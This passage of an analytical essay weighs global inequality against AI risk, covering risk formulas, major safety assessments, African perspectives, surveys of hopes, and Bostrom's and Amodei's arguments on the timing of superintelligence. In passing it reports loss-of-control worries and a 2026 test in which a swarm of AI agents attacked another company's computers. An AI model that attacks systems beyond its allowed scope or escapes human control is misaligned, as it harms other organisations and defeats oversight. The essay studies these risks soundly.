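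Different claims about inequality and AI risk need different evidence. Income statistics can show that a gap has grown. Showing that poverty makes a cyberattack worse requires comparing similar attacks in rich and poor places. Showing that inequality causes danger is hardest, because it requires estimating how much danger there would be in a more equal world. It's easy to mistake evidence for one claim as support for another. For example, a generator would help a Malawian hospital survive a cyberattack, but it wouldn't make the attack less likely.

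### How the unit of measurement changes the answer

Researchers who study floods and earthquakes often use the formula

risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability.

*Hazard* is the chance of a damaging event, *exposure* is the number of people or the amount of property in its path, and *vulnerability* is the fraction that the event would destroy. Inequality raises vulnerability if it makes other harms worse, and raises hazard if it makes a damaging event more likely. None of the three terms includes inequality as a harm in itself, unless the assessor counts it among the losses.

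Suppose an AI-assisted attack shuts down electronic payments in two countries of ten million people each. In the richer country, people earn $50,000 a year and lose 1% of a year's income. In the poorer country, they earn $1,500 and lose 10%, because few of them have savings or another way to pay. An assessor who measures harm in dollars will conclude that the richer country suffers more, since it loses $5 billion and the poorer one loses $1.5 billion.

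But losing $150 probably hurts someone who earns $1,500 more than losing $500 hurts someone who earns $50,000. Economists often represent this with *logarithmic utility*, which assumes that wellbeing rises with the logarithm of income. A 1% loss then hurts everyone equally, and a dollar is worth 33 times as much to the poorer person. The 1% loss in the richer country reduces each person's wellbeing by −ln(0.99), or about 0.010, and the 10% loss in the poorer country reduces it by −ln(0.90), or about 0.105.

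| What the assessor counts | Richer country | Poorer country | Which appears to lose more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollars | $5 billion | $1.5 billion | The richer, by a factor of 3.3 |
| Share of a year's income | 1% | 10% | The poorer, by a factor of 10 |
| Logarithmic utility per person | 0.010 | 0.105 | The poorer, by a factor of about 10 |
| People who fall below $3 a day | None | None | Neither |

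Some economists think the value of extra money falls faster than a logarithm implies as people get richer. If wellbeing rose with −1/income instead of the logarithm of income, the poorer country's loss would be about 370 times as large as the richer one's.

The last row uses the World Bank's line for extreme poverty and ignores differences in prices. A person who earned $1,500 a year still has $3.70 a day after losing a tenth of it, so nobody falls below the line if everyone loses the same amount. If the same $1.5 billion came from only a quarter of the population, those 2.5 million people would each be left with about $2.50 a day and fall into extreme poverty.

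How an assessment measures losses affects who gets help. Suppose a donor could halve the losses in only one country, saving $2.5 billion in the richer country or $0.75 billion in the poorer one. The donor would protect the richer country if they counted dollars, but would clearly choose the poorer one if they used logarithmic utility. Dollar losses are useful to an insurer that has to pay the claims, but they don't reliably show who will suffer most.

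Whether a risk assessment counts deaths or lost output matters even for human extinction, when vulnerability would be 100% everywhere. Poorer countries have more than four-fifths of the world's people, so they would have the same share of the deaths, but most of the lost output would be in rich countries.

The formula also shows why a rich country might care about inequality even if it were selfish. Suppose the attack on payments has a 2% chance of happening each year, which gives the richer country an expected loss of $100 million a year. Now suppose criminals can organize the attack from the poorer country because its police have no cybercrime unit, and this raises the chance to 3% and the expected loss to $150 million. The richer country would then find it worth paying up to $50 million a year for a unit that brought the chance back to 2%. This argument depends on how much weak policing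 raises the chance of an attack, and real assessors usually don't have that number.

### Is inequality an existential risk factor?

The philosopher Toby Ord gives a general way to think about inequality as a cause. In *The Precipice* (2020), he defines an *existential risk factor* as something that raises the chance of an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, whether or not it would be catastrophic by itself. He measures a factor's contribution as

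P(catastrophe, with the factor at its present level) − P(catastrophe, with the factor at its lowest level).

Ord's main example is war between great powers. He guesses that if such a war were certain not to happen in the next century, about a tenth of the existential risk would disappear. He puts the total risk at one in six, so by his estimates war contributes more than one and a half percentage points, more than most of the individual threats he discusses.

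There seems to be no comparable estimate for global inequality. To make one, somebody would have to show that unequal gains from AI lead to conflict, weak institutions or distrust, and that these make an AI catastrophe more likely.

Even without AI, the evidence on whether inequality leads to conflict is mixed. Fearon and Laitin (2003), in *Ethnicity, Insurgency, and Civil War*, found that civil wars were more common in poorer countries, but that income inequality within a country didn't help to predict them. Cederman, Weidmann and Gleditsch (2011), in *Horizontal Inequalities and Ethnonationalist Civil War*, found that inequality between ethnic groups did help to predict them. We can't infer much from either result about the gap between Malawi and the United States, because their citizens don't compete for control of the same government.

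Some evidence suggests that AI makes conflict worse where institutions are weak. Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025) report in *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* that deepfakes and AI-generated hate speech worsened ethnic conflict during the Tigray War in Ethiopia. They also say that altered audio clips and automated accounts spread false stories and inflamed ethnic tensions during Kenya's 2022 elections. In their view, people who live far from government offices are easier to mislead because no officials are there to contradict rumours. These examples do not show how much violence there would have been without AI.

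A local disaster doesn't easily become a global catastrophe. A war in Ethiopia is a disaster for Ethiopians, but it doesn't obviously change how carefully a Californian company tests its models. Distrust could more plausibly lead to a global catastrophe. A country that felt cheated over AI might hide an accident or reject inspections, much as Indonesia withheld its bird flu samples. Weak policing could plausibly lead to one too, since the scam centres that worry Kraprayoon already harm people on other continents.

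Ord's calculation also assumes that we know whether more or less inequality would reduce the risk. If countries became more equal because a hundred of them could train frontier models, the chance of catastrophe might well rise. Better police forces and fairer treaties would be much less likely to have that effect. "Inequality" is therefore probably too broad to be a useful risk factor, and an assessor would do better to study weak policing and exclusion from negotiations separately. The case that these problems make criminal misuse of AI more likely is fairly good, but the case that they make AI systems more likely to escape their makers' control is speculative, because nearly all the makers are in the United States and China.

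### What the main assessments include

#### The International AI Safety Report

After the first AI safety summit in 2023, governments asked the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to lead a scientific review of AI's risks. The resulting *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) gave a section to the "global AI divide", which it treated as a harm and listed among the systemic risks. Another section covered societal risk factors that contribute to many dangers at once, chiefly competition between developers and slow regulation.

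Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) limit the *International AI Safety Report 2026* to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI's capabilities. They dropped bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, along with the section on the global AI divide. They give loss of control about eight pages and inequality within and between countries one paragraph, in the section on jobs. There they warn that AI may move income from workers to owners and give companies less reason to send work abroad.

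The same section reports that over half of working-age people use AI in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, compared with under 10% in many lower-income economies. These figures don't measure the consequences of that gap. Bengio and colleagues caution that risks may take different forms in different countries because infrastructure and institutions differ. But they organize their assessment by type of risk, so a reader in Malawi has to work out how a cyberattack would affect the country.

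They narrowed the subject partly to avoid duplicating the work of the UN's scientific panel, which Bengio also co-chairs, with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. The omission therefore doesn't show that he thinks inequality is unimportant.

#### The UN scientific panel

The 40 members of the United Nations panel discuss inequality and loss of control in the same document. They call distribution the core unresolved question about AI's economic effects. In one scenario they cite, machines do nearly all work and output rises about tenfold, but real wages fall sharply and workers' share of income drops from around 60% towards zero. They also treat inequality as a factor that worsens other harms, and say that the Global South is disproportionately exposed to misuse because it has less capacity to limit the damage. They pay less attention to inequality as a cause of danger. They warn that competition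 between companies and countries could lower safety standards, but this competition is most intense among the richest of them.

The panel also considers unequal influence, reporting that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, take no part in the main discussions on governing AI. A country can have wide access to chatbots without having any say over their safeguards.

Most studies of AI's economic effects cover rich countries, large firms and formal jobs. The panel cites a fall of roughly 15% in the relative employment of young Americans in jobs exposed to AI, while Danish data show almost no effect on employment or wages. When results differ this much between two rich countries, neither reliably predicts AI's effects in a poorer country such as Kenya. Risk assessments can easily underestimate a risk in poor countries if nobody has measured it there.

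The panel will publish its first full assessment in 2027. In a United Nations (2026) press release about its preliminary assessment, the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said that "AI will not close divides by itself" because its benefits go where skills, data and institutions already exist.

#### The MIT AI Risk Repository

Slattery and colleagues built the *AI Risk Repository* (2024) at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology from existing lists of risks. The first version had 777 entries from 43 documents, and it has since grown considerably. Its categories include "power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits" and "increased inequality and decline in employment quality", as well as AI that pursues its own goals in conflict with human goals.

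The repository is useful for checking whether an assessment has missed a risk, but it doesn't estimate how likely or how bad each risk is. In the first version, about three-quarters of the documents mentioned socioeconomic or environmental harms, and a similar share mentioned failures of AI systems themselves. These figures reflect what writers worry about and don't show that the two dangers are equally large. Sorting risks into separate categories also makes it hard to see when one risk causes another.

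#### The EU code and the companies' frameworks

Some assessments guide developers on when to act. The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is meant to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers of the most powerful models who follow the code must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks, such as the concentration of power and threats to economic security. The code lists the vulnerability of particular groups as a source of risk, which could include poverty. But the Act defines a systemic risk partly by its impact on the EU market. On a plain reading, an AI failure that ruined a million Malawian farmers wouldn't qualify unless it also affected that market.

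Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) covers similar risks and adds harmful manipulation and models that might undermine human control. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which the company rewrote in February 2026, also concentrates on catastrophic dangers such as biological weapons. None of the three companies has a threshold for inequality.

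OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The first test counts lives equally everywhere, but the second makes economic damage in poor countries less likely to qualify. An attack that wiped out a whole year of Malawi's output, little more than $10 billion, would fall far short of the economic threshold.

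The table summarizes where inequality appears in each assessment.

| Assessment | Inequality as a harm | Inequality as a multiplier of other harms | Inequality as a cause of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues | One paragraph | A general caution | No separate treatment |
| United Nations panel | A central question | Yes, especially for misuse and cyberattacks | Little, apart from competition |
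| MIT repository | Two categories | Only through AI that works worse for some groups | No links between risks |
| EU code | Developers may identify it | Through vulnerable groups | No |
| Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind | No | No | No |
| Segun and colleagues | Lost jobs and foreign dependence | Weak institutions and infrastructure | Disinformation that feeds conflict |

### An African list of risks

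Segun, Abungu, Adan, Wiaterek and their colleagues are researchers and practitioners, mostly at African institutions. They borrow the three headings Bengio's team used in 2025 (malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks) but put rather different risks under them.

Segun and colleagues begin their discussion of malicious use with governments and elections instead of biological weapons. Ugandan police said that facial recognition cameras had helped them arrest more than 836 suspects, and activists fear that the government will use the cameras against its opponents. Segun and colleagues also worry about dependence on foreign suppliers. They cite a report that Huawei cameras were used to spy on the African Union's headquarters in Addis Ababa. The Chinese government denies this. They list harm to women and girls separately because people use deepfakes to humiliate female politicians and journalists.

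The two teams use "loss of control" for different dangers. Bengio and colleagues use it to mean that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Segun and colleagues use it in a passage about armed groups that might capture AI-enabled weapons and private military contractors who use AI without oversight. In both of those cases, people still control the weapons, but they are the wrong people.

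They count environmental harm as a systemic risk, a category Bengio's team dropped in 2026. The Agbogbloshie dump in Ghana receives about 15,000 tons of electronic waste, and faster replacement of AI hardware could add to it. They also expect automation to threaten call centres in countries such as Kenya and Ghana, citing a chatbot that the telecoms company MTN introduced for customer queries.

Some of the evidence that Segun and colleagues cite concerns AI only indirectly. They don't show that AI spread the false rumours that people in the Democratic Republic of Congo heard before attacking health workers during Ebola outbreaks. The roughly 840 million cyber threats that Kenya recorded in three months of 2024 include threats of every kind, and the waste at Agbogbloshie comes from all sorts of electronics. These cases are better evidence of vulnerability than of a hazard that AI has created,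 because they show existing problems that a new source of rumours, attacks or waste would add to.

Segun and colleagues fear that a focus on technical safety will lead governments to overlook social and economic harm. They propose policy based on human rights, an African AI Safety Institute, public education about AI, and a yearly African Union forum on AI safety and security. They also want a system that detects deepfakes and coordinated disinformation early and is tested in at least 25 African languages.

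However, they don't reject frontier safety. They want the institute to get enough computing power to evaluate frontier models, which is difficult on a continent that has less than 1% of the world's supercomputers. They also have little existing work to build on. Of 41 African countries in one survey, only 11 showed any activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability, and only Kenya had all three of government rules, government action and work by other organizations.

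Priorities also depend on what people can do. An African government may be able to protect its next election from deepfakes, but it can't make an American company delay a model. It could therefore reasonably spend most of its effort on elections even if it thought loss of control was the greater danger. African views differ, though, and Chege puts frontier systems at the centre of AI safety.

### Does inequality belong in the same assessment as loss of control?

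People who want to assess AI risk and global inequality together argue that assessing them separately misses some of the causes of harm and many of its victims. Orembo objects to frontier tests that ignore weak courts and regulators, and the same objection applies to any assessment that examines only the model. Some facts are also relevant to both subjects. The UN panel reports that about 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters is in the United States and 15% is in China. An economist might use those figures to predict who will profit from AI, while a safety researcher might use them to work out which governments could inspect or shut down a dangerous system. The researcher might conclude that most of the world would depend on the American and Chinese governments to do it.

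Those who want separate assessments are mainly concerned with *thresholds*, the test results that oblige a developer to act. A threshold works best if the developer can check it before release and knows how to respond. If a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, the developer can withhold the model or add safeguards. Nobody could run a similar test for inequality, because a model's effect on the gap between countries depends on prices, taxes and electricity supplies, and may take years to appear. Withholding a model because it would widen the gap could also hurt poor people who might later have used a cheap version.

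Combining loss of control and inequality into a single score would be worse still. Suppose a regulator scored each model from 0 to 10 on each risk and intervened only if the average was above 6. A model with a dangerous 9 for loss of control and a mild 2 for inequality would average 5.5, so the regulator would not intervene.

The UN panel's report can discuss poverty and deceptive AI in neighbouring chapters without adding them together, and doing so can help governments notice connections between them. The panel's mandate is to describe the science without prescribing policy, so its report contains no thresholds to blur. The objection that including inequality blurs thresholds is much stronger against the frameworks that companies use to decide whether to release a model. But the panel notes that developers set their own thresholds and that nobody outside verifies them in a standardized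 way, so keeping inequality out doesn't make the thresholds sound.

Companies could also count harm to poor people more fairly without creating a threshold for inequality. OpenAI, for example, could keep its three kinds of dangerous capability but add a second economic test to its definition of severe harm, such as whether ten million people lose a tenth of their annual income. The attack on payments would then count as severe in the poorer country, where it cost $1.5 billion, but not in the richer one, where it cost $5 billion. The company would still need good estimates of what an attack would do in countries that economists have barely studied.

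## Do the needs and hopes of poorer people favour faster AI development?

Risk assessments estimate how AI might affect poorer countries but rarely cover what people there want from it. Many seem hopeful, and many have urgent problems that better AI might solve. Whether slowing AI down would sacrifice their interests to the fears of richer people depends on how much they would lose from a delay and how much danger it would remove, and their hopes are little evidence of either.

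### Who is hopeful about AI?

In December 2025 Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, invited everyone with a Claude account to tell an AI interviewer what they hoped for and feared from AI. In one week, 80,508 people in 159 countries took part. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports that 67% of them felt positive about AI overall, with no country below 60%. People in poorer regions tended to be more positive and less worried.

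| Region | Negative about AI | Worried about jobs and the economy | Voiced no concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 24.2% | 18.2% | 18% |
| South Asia | 30.8% | 21.5% | 17% |
| Central Asia | 31.1% | 15.9% | 17% |
| North America | 34.5% | 24.6% | 8% |
| Oceania | 35.5% | 24.3% | 8% |
| Western Europe | 35.6% | 22.5% | 9% |

Anthropic's chart labels the first of these measures "AI sentiment", which could mislead readers into thinking Africans liked AI least. The worldwide average of 33% and the 67% who felt positive add up to 100%, so the negative group probably includes people with neutral views.

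People in Africa, South and Central Asia and Latin America were also especially likely to want AI to help them start a business without investors or staff. An entrepreneur in Cameroon who could not afford many failures called AI "an equalizer". Help with learning was the main hope of 14% of people in Central Asia and 13% in South Asia, compared with 8% worldwide, and many there mentioned a shortage of teachers or the price of private tutors.

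But these people are a poor guide to what people in poverty think. All of them already used Claude, and only about 2,000 lived in Sub-Saharan Africa, compared with about 23,000 in North America. In low-income countries, fewer than one internet user in a hundred had adopted even ChatGPT by April 2025. Daniel Björkegren, writing for the Center for Global Development, a research institute, thinks the early users there are mostly wealthy people whose lives resemble those of people in rich countries. One clue is that Claude users in countries with little AI use are more likely than others to ask for help with programming. He suggests that AI companies publish figures on how people who have cheap phones or write in local languages use their products. Some poorer people do use AI. His team found that a group of teachers in Sierra Leone used a custom chatbot more often than web search.

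Differences in who chooses to use AI could explain the whole gap between users' opinions in Africa and North America. Suppose that 35% of people dislike AI in both a rich country and a poor one. In the rich country, half of people use a chatbot regardless of their opinion of AI, so 35% of users dislike AI. In the poor country, using a chatbot costs a large share of a person's income, so only 6% of people who dislike AI use one, compared with 10% of everyone else. Only 24% of users there would then dislike AI, although the two populations have the same opinions.

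The interviewer also asked about people's hopes first, and then about how AI could develop in ways that went against them. Claude rated the answers, and The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want* points out that the company running the study had also made the interviewer. These features of the study may have made everyone sound more enthusiastic, but they don't easily explain why Kenyans would sound more enthusiastic than Canadians.

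Anthropic offers several explanations besides selection. People in emerging economies often see a new technology as an opportunity rather than a threat. They worried less about jobs, and worry about jobs predicted a person's overall view of AI better than any other concern. AI has also spread less in these regions, so losing a job to it may feel remote, especially to people with more pressing money problems. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) partly supports this last explanation, since people whose own jobs were more exposed to AI worried more about losing them. If low exposure is the reason for the optimism, some of it may fade as AI spreads to more offices in Nairobi and Manila.

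Surveys that try to represent whole populations show a similar but less consistent pattern. In 2025, KPMG and the University of Melbourne found more trust in AI in emerging economies than in advanced ones, and Ipsos found more excitement in South-East Asia than in English-speaking countries. Both relied heavily on online samples, and Ipsos warns that its respondents in countries such as Mexico and South Africa are more urban, educated or affluent than the general population. The Pew Research Center, which makes more effort to reach people who are offline, found that about half of adults in Brazil were more concerned than excited about AI, much as in the United States. It also found that few people in Kenya or India had heard a lot about AI. The optimism in many poorer countries is therefore probably real, but nobody knows much about the views of the poorest people, many of whom may not have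 formed any yet.

### What a hopeful user can know

When Anthropic asked people whether AI had ever taken a step towards what they wanted, 81% said yes. People are well placed to judge whether AI has helped them. For example, a student in India whose professor won't take many questions knows better than any economist whether a chatbot that answers at 2 a.m. has helped.

But like the clinicians in Nairobi, the student can't tell from good answers whether the company will be able to control much more capable models, and worried users can't tell either. Only 6.7% of the people Anthropic interviewed mentioned uncontrollable AI, extinction or similar dangers, but the danger would be no greater if 60% had. Hopes do matter to the weighing claim, which requires some idea of what people would gain and how much they would value it.

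The interviews offer little evidence about speed, because nobody asked people how fast AI should advance. Existing models can already provide much of what they wanted, such as a tutor or help with a business plan. The hopes that most clearly depend on more capable AI are curing diseases and ending poverty. Anthropic put these under "societal transformation", and 9.4% of people named something in that category as what they wanted most. The strongest argument for faster development concerns these hopes, and it depends on how many people would die waiting for cures and an end to poverty.

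### Bostrom's case against a long wait

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) to a dangerous operation on a patient who will otherwise die. Disease, ageing and accidents kill about 170,000 people a day. Bostrom asks what would be best for people who are already alive, and leaves the interests of future generations for another paper.

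His first calculation compares launching superintelligence now with never doing so. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left. If the launch went well, medicine would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, and at a 20-year-old's death rate people would live about 1,400 more years on average. If the launch has a chance x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

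which is true for any x below about 97%.

Few people propose never building superintelligence, so the more useful calculation is about when. Each year of waiting gives safety researchers time to reduce the risk, but some people die who would otherwise have lived to benefit. Bostrom finds that the best wait is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)].

Here p is the risk of a launch today, m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), m₁ is the yearly death rate afterwards (1/1,400), and r is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. If the formula gives zero or less, launching immediately is best. The table shows the results for several values.

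| Risk of extinction if launched today | Risk falls by 1% a year | Risk falls by 10% a year | Risk falls by 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch now | Launch now | 7 months |
| 20% | Launch now | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | Launch now | 9 years | 4 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 5 years |

Suppose an AI launch has a 20% risk of failure, and safety work reduces that risk by a tenth each year. Waiting one year lowers the risk from 20% to 18%. The average person also has a 2.5% chance of dying during that year, but they lose out only if the launch would have succeeded. Since the chance of success is 80%, this loss is also about two percentage points. The gain and the loss nearly cancel, so a short wait is best. Waiting is pointless if safety work achieves almost nothing, unless the risk is enormous. A few years are enough if safety work reduces the risk very quickly.

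Bostrom adds that people who care less about the distant future, or who dislike gambling with the life they have, should usually wait somewhat longer. He also advises moving quickly to build a system, and thinks the best time to pause is after developers have built it but before they deploy it widely, because they can then test the system itself.

The table probably exaggerates the harm of waiting. Bostrom's simplification that one person in 40 dies each year implies about 205 million deaths next year. The real number, at 170,000 a day, is about 62 million, because most people are young enough to be in little danger for decades. With the real death rate, the best wait for a 20% risk that falls by a tenth a year is about 11 years instead of 8 months. It should be a little less, since today's population would be older and die faster by then, but the simplification clearly makes a large difference.

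When Bostrom posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on an online forum, he advised readers not to fixate on the numbers, and he writes in the paper that the analysis doesn't support any policy on its own. These caveats didn't satisfy the mathematician Olle Häggström. In *Full speed ahead*, he reads the paper as mostly a case for rushing, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

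### Do the worst off lose most by waiting?

Bostrom thinks that people who are old, ill, poor or miserable should generally want advanced AI to be launched earlier. They have less to lose if it goes wrong, and the old and ill can't wait as long for the risk to fall. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, his formula implies that someone who can expect to live ten more years should wait only about 4 months, while someone who can expect 40 should wait 9 years. If society gives extra weight to the worst off, as *prioritarians* recommend, the best launch date for society as a whole is earlier.

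Bostrom argues that people in poor countries are no better able to wait for superintelligence, because although they are younger, they have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries. But the number of lives lost to a year's delay depends on how many people die that year, and by that measure poor countries don't lose the most. About 6 in every 1,000 Malawians die each year, compared with about 12 in every 1,000 Germans, who are much older. If superintelligence would end nearly all deaths, a year's delay would lead to twice as many deaths per head in Germany as in Malawi. The Malawians who die are younger, though, and many have illnesses that doctors already know how to treat.

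Bostrom's model also gives the new medicine to everyone. He recognizes that people in leading countries might benefit more, but treats this as outside the paper's scope. For a farmer in Malawi, it may matter more than the date. Suppose she has a one-in-a-hundred chance of getting the treatment and will otherwise live another 40 years. A launch now then raises her life expectancy only if

(1 − x) × (0.01 × 1,400 + 0.99 × 40) > 40,

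so the highest risk worth taking falls from 97% to 25%. With a one-in-ten chance, it is 77%. These are still very large risks, so the farmer wouldn't want the world to give up on superintelligence altogether. But if she is unlikely to get the treatment, she has much less reason to hurry.

### Amodei's hopes, and his call to slow down

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written essays on what AI might do for poor countries and on why its developers should slow down. In the first, *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he says that most people underestimate both how good and how bad powerful AI could be. He admits that many existing health measures still don't reach everyone, and that output per person is about $2,000 in Sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States. His "dream scenario", as AI for Less Suffering quotes it, is for developing economies to grow by 20% a year, with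 half of the growth coming from better economic decisions made with AI and half from the spread of technologies that AI had helped to develop.

At that rate, output would grow from $2,000 to $75,000 per person in about 20 years, or a few years more with a growing population. If the boom began a year late, someone on $2,000 would miss $400 in the first year and more in each of the next several years. Delay would have this cost only if the scenario is realistic, and even China grew by only about 10% a year in its fastest decades. Schram (2024), in *The AI Development Fallacy*, replies to Amodei that mobile internet has reached even remote places over two decades without transforming the societies there, and doubts that AI alone will do better.

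Two years later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) still has these hopes. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, and recalls that his own father died of a disease that became curable a few years afterwards. Yet he wants companies to improve their models more slowly. AI now helps to build its successors, and he fears this could make it advance faster than people's ability to understand and control it. He was also alarmed when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the computers of another company, Hugging Face, during a test in July 2026. He believes that spending "an extra year or two" on alignment before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

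Amodei therefore accepts that delay has serious downsides but thinks it is justified. His company competes in the race he wants to slow, so he has an interest in how people see it, but his judgement is easy to examine with some arithmetic.

### A break-even calculation

Suppose that a year's delay would cost one million lives that more capable AI would have saved. Extinction would kill all 8.2 billion people now alive. Even if we ignore everyone who might be born later, the delay saves more lives than it costs if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than

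1,000,000 ÷ 8,200,000,000 ≈ 0.00012,

or about 0.012 percentage points. This is a small probability, but not an absurdly small one. Road crashes kill about 1.2 million people a year, so the average person's chance of dying in one this year is slightly higher, and governments take a good deal of trouble over road safety.

If existing models could save four-fifths of the million people anyway, only 200,000 lives would depend on faster progress, and the break-even figure would fall to about 0.0024 percentage points. Under Bostrom's assumptions, AI could prevent nearly every death, so a year's delay would lead to about 62 million deaths and would have to cut the risk by about 0.76 percentage points to break even.

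The last column of the next table shows how long it would be worth waiting if the risk of extinction started at 10% and fell by a tenth of its current level each year. The risk would fall by 1 percentage point in the first year, 0.9 in the second, and so on. Waiting another year is worthwhile as long as it cuts the risk by at least the break-even figure.

| Lives that a year's delay costs | Break-even cut in the risk | Worthwhile wait |
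|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 0.0024 points | 58 years |
| 1 million | 0.012 points | 42 years |
| 62 million | 0.76 points | 3 years |

This table is a poor basis for planning a 42-year pause, because it assumes that safety researchers would keep making progress for decades without better models to study, and that no company or country would cheat. All three rows use the same assumptions about safety, so the wait falls from 58 years to 3 only because they differ on how many deaths AI could prevent. Two people who agree completely about alignment could therefore disagree by half a century about the best date.

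The calculation also leaves out the victims' ages and the harm of poverty itself. If the million victims of delay were mostly small children, they would each lose perhaps 60 years of life, compared with about 40 for the average victim of extinction. Counting years instead of lives raises the break-even figure from 0.012 to 0.018 points. If each of the roughly 800 million people in extreme poverty would give up a month of life to have AI's benefits a year sooner, those months would total about 67 million years, as much as 1.7 million people would lose at 40 years each. Adding those 1.7 million to the original million lives raises the figure to about 0.03 points. Counting future generations would lower it, probably by much more than these adjustments raise it.

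None of these changes would affect the decision of someone who thought a year of safety work would cut the risk by one percentage point, or of someone who thought the total risk was below 0.01%. In the second case, even a delay that removed all the risk would cause more deaths than it prevented. People with such different estimates can't settle their disagreement by appealing to the needs of the poor.

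### Would a faster frontier help the poor sooner?

The figure of a million lives was invented. One reason to suspect that the real figure is lower is that small AI and other existing tools could do much of the good without further advances at the frontier. Bostrom's own analysis supports this. He notes that if we became confident that medical progress would cut age-related decline by 90% within five years, even without superintelligence, it might make sense to wait 50 years before launching superintelligence, because most people would live to see it. He allows that less general forms of AI might produce such a breakthrough. As these systems get better at medicine, people lose less by waiting for more dangerous ones.

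The other reason is that many people die from diseases that already have cheap remedies. Malaria kills around 600,000 people a year, most of them young African children, although bed nets and drugs that cost a few dollars can prevent or cure most cases. A medicine invented by AI would have to reach these children through the same clinics and supply routes.

However, a delay can still do harm when distribution is slow. Suppose a new medicine saves 100,000 lives in its first year, 200,000 in its second and so on, until it saves a million a year. If it arrives one year late, it saves 100,000 fewer people in each of the first ten years, a million in total. The loss is as large as if everyone could have had the medicine at once, but it is spread over a decade.

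A delay in AI development does no harm if something else would hold up its benefits for longer. If a medicine needs refrigeration and a village won't have electricity until 2040, the village gains nothing if a company invents the medicine in 2030 rather than 2031. Many of the poorest people are probably in this position for at least some of AI's benefits. Getting electricity a year sooner would help them more than getting more advanced AI ten years sooner. AI might also speed up electrification, for instance by helping engineers plan the grid, but somebody would still have to pay for the cables.

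Governments and companies could slow the development of the most capable systems while spending more on distributing those that already exist. A poor person who had to choose between more capable systems and wider access to existing ones might well choose wider access. But slowing development doesn't automatically fund distribution, and people in Malawi could reasonably be annoyed by a campaign for a pause that did nothing to provide malaria nets.

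### Risk without consent

Poor people also have as much to lose from a catastrophe as anyone. Suppose that the million people who would die because of a year's delay all live in poorer countries, and that we ignore every death in rich ones. About 6.8 billion people live in poorer countries, so the delay would still save more lives there than it took, on average, if it cut the risk of extinction by more than about 0.015 percentage points. That threshold is almost the same as the one for someone who cares about everybody.

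Bostrom's heart patient can refuse the operation, but a farmer in Malawi has no say over an AI launch in California. Many people believe it is wrong to put someone in serious danger without their agreement, even if they will probably benefit. A surgeon who operates on an unwilling patient, for example, wrongs him even if he recovers. In The New Times, a Rwandan newspaper, a senior state attorney asks who "we" are when experts discuss what we must do about AI, and whether the word includes refugees, rural women or Tuareg nomads.

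Defenders of speed can reply that delay also harms people without their consent. A woman who dies of cancer the year before AI cures it never agreed to wait. Some philosophers would say that a developer who launches a lethal system kills people, while one who waits only fails to save them, and that killing is worse. Others think this difference matters little morally when the numbers of people are large. But unlike extinction, a year's delay leaves the survivors free to choose again the next year.

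The objection can't require everyone's agreement. Power stations and new roads endanger people who never agreed to them, and a rule that gave each person a veto would block almost every project. A more reasonable rule might allow such risks when they are small and the people who bear them share the benefits and have some say through a fair procedure. Frontier AI does badly by this test, because a 5% chance of killing everybody is far greater than the risk from a power station, and people in poorer countries have no guaranteed share of the benefits and almost no say.

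Anthropic's interviewer never asked what chance of death people would accept in return for a cure, so the optimism in those interviews is only weak evidence that poorer people would accept the risks of faster AI development. Someone can be pleased with an AI maths tutor without accepting a 5% risk of extinction. Researchers could explain the arguments on both sides to representative groups, including people without internet access, and then ask them. The explanation would probably take some time, given the Rwandan attorney's remark that public understanding of AI is still shallow in many developing countries.

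Poorer people would probably disagree about how soon they want advanced AI. Under Bostrom's formula for when to launch it, an ill grandmother and her healthy daughter could reasonably want dates years apart, although each might change her mind for the other's sake. About four in ten people in Sub-Saharan Africa are under 15, and someone else would have to decide for them.

Citizens of rich countries have little direct say either. In Anthropic's survey of Americans, only 15% trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used. But Americans can at least vote for politicians who promise to regulate these companies. Amodei agrees that "society must have a say in how this technology is used", and thinks a slower pace would leave more time for public debate. The argument from consent implies that a company shouldn't claim to be taking the risk on behalf of people it hasn't consulted. It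 doesn't settle what pace is best, since poor people might want AI sooner if they could choose.

### Does delay buy any safety?

All of this assumes that a delay reduces the risk, and it might not. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models then were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He calls current models a "gold mine" by comparison. If he is right, a year's delay now reduces the risk much more than it would have in 2023.

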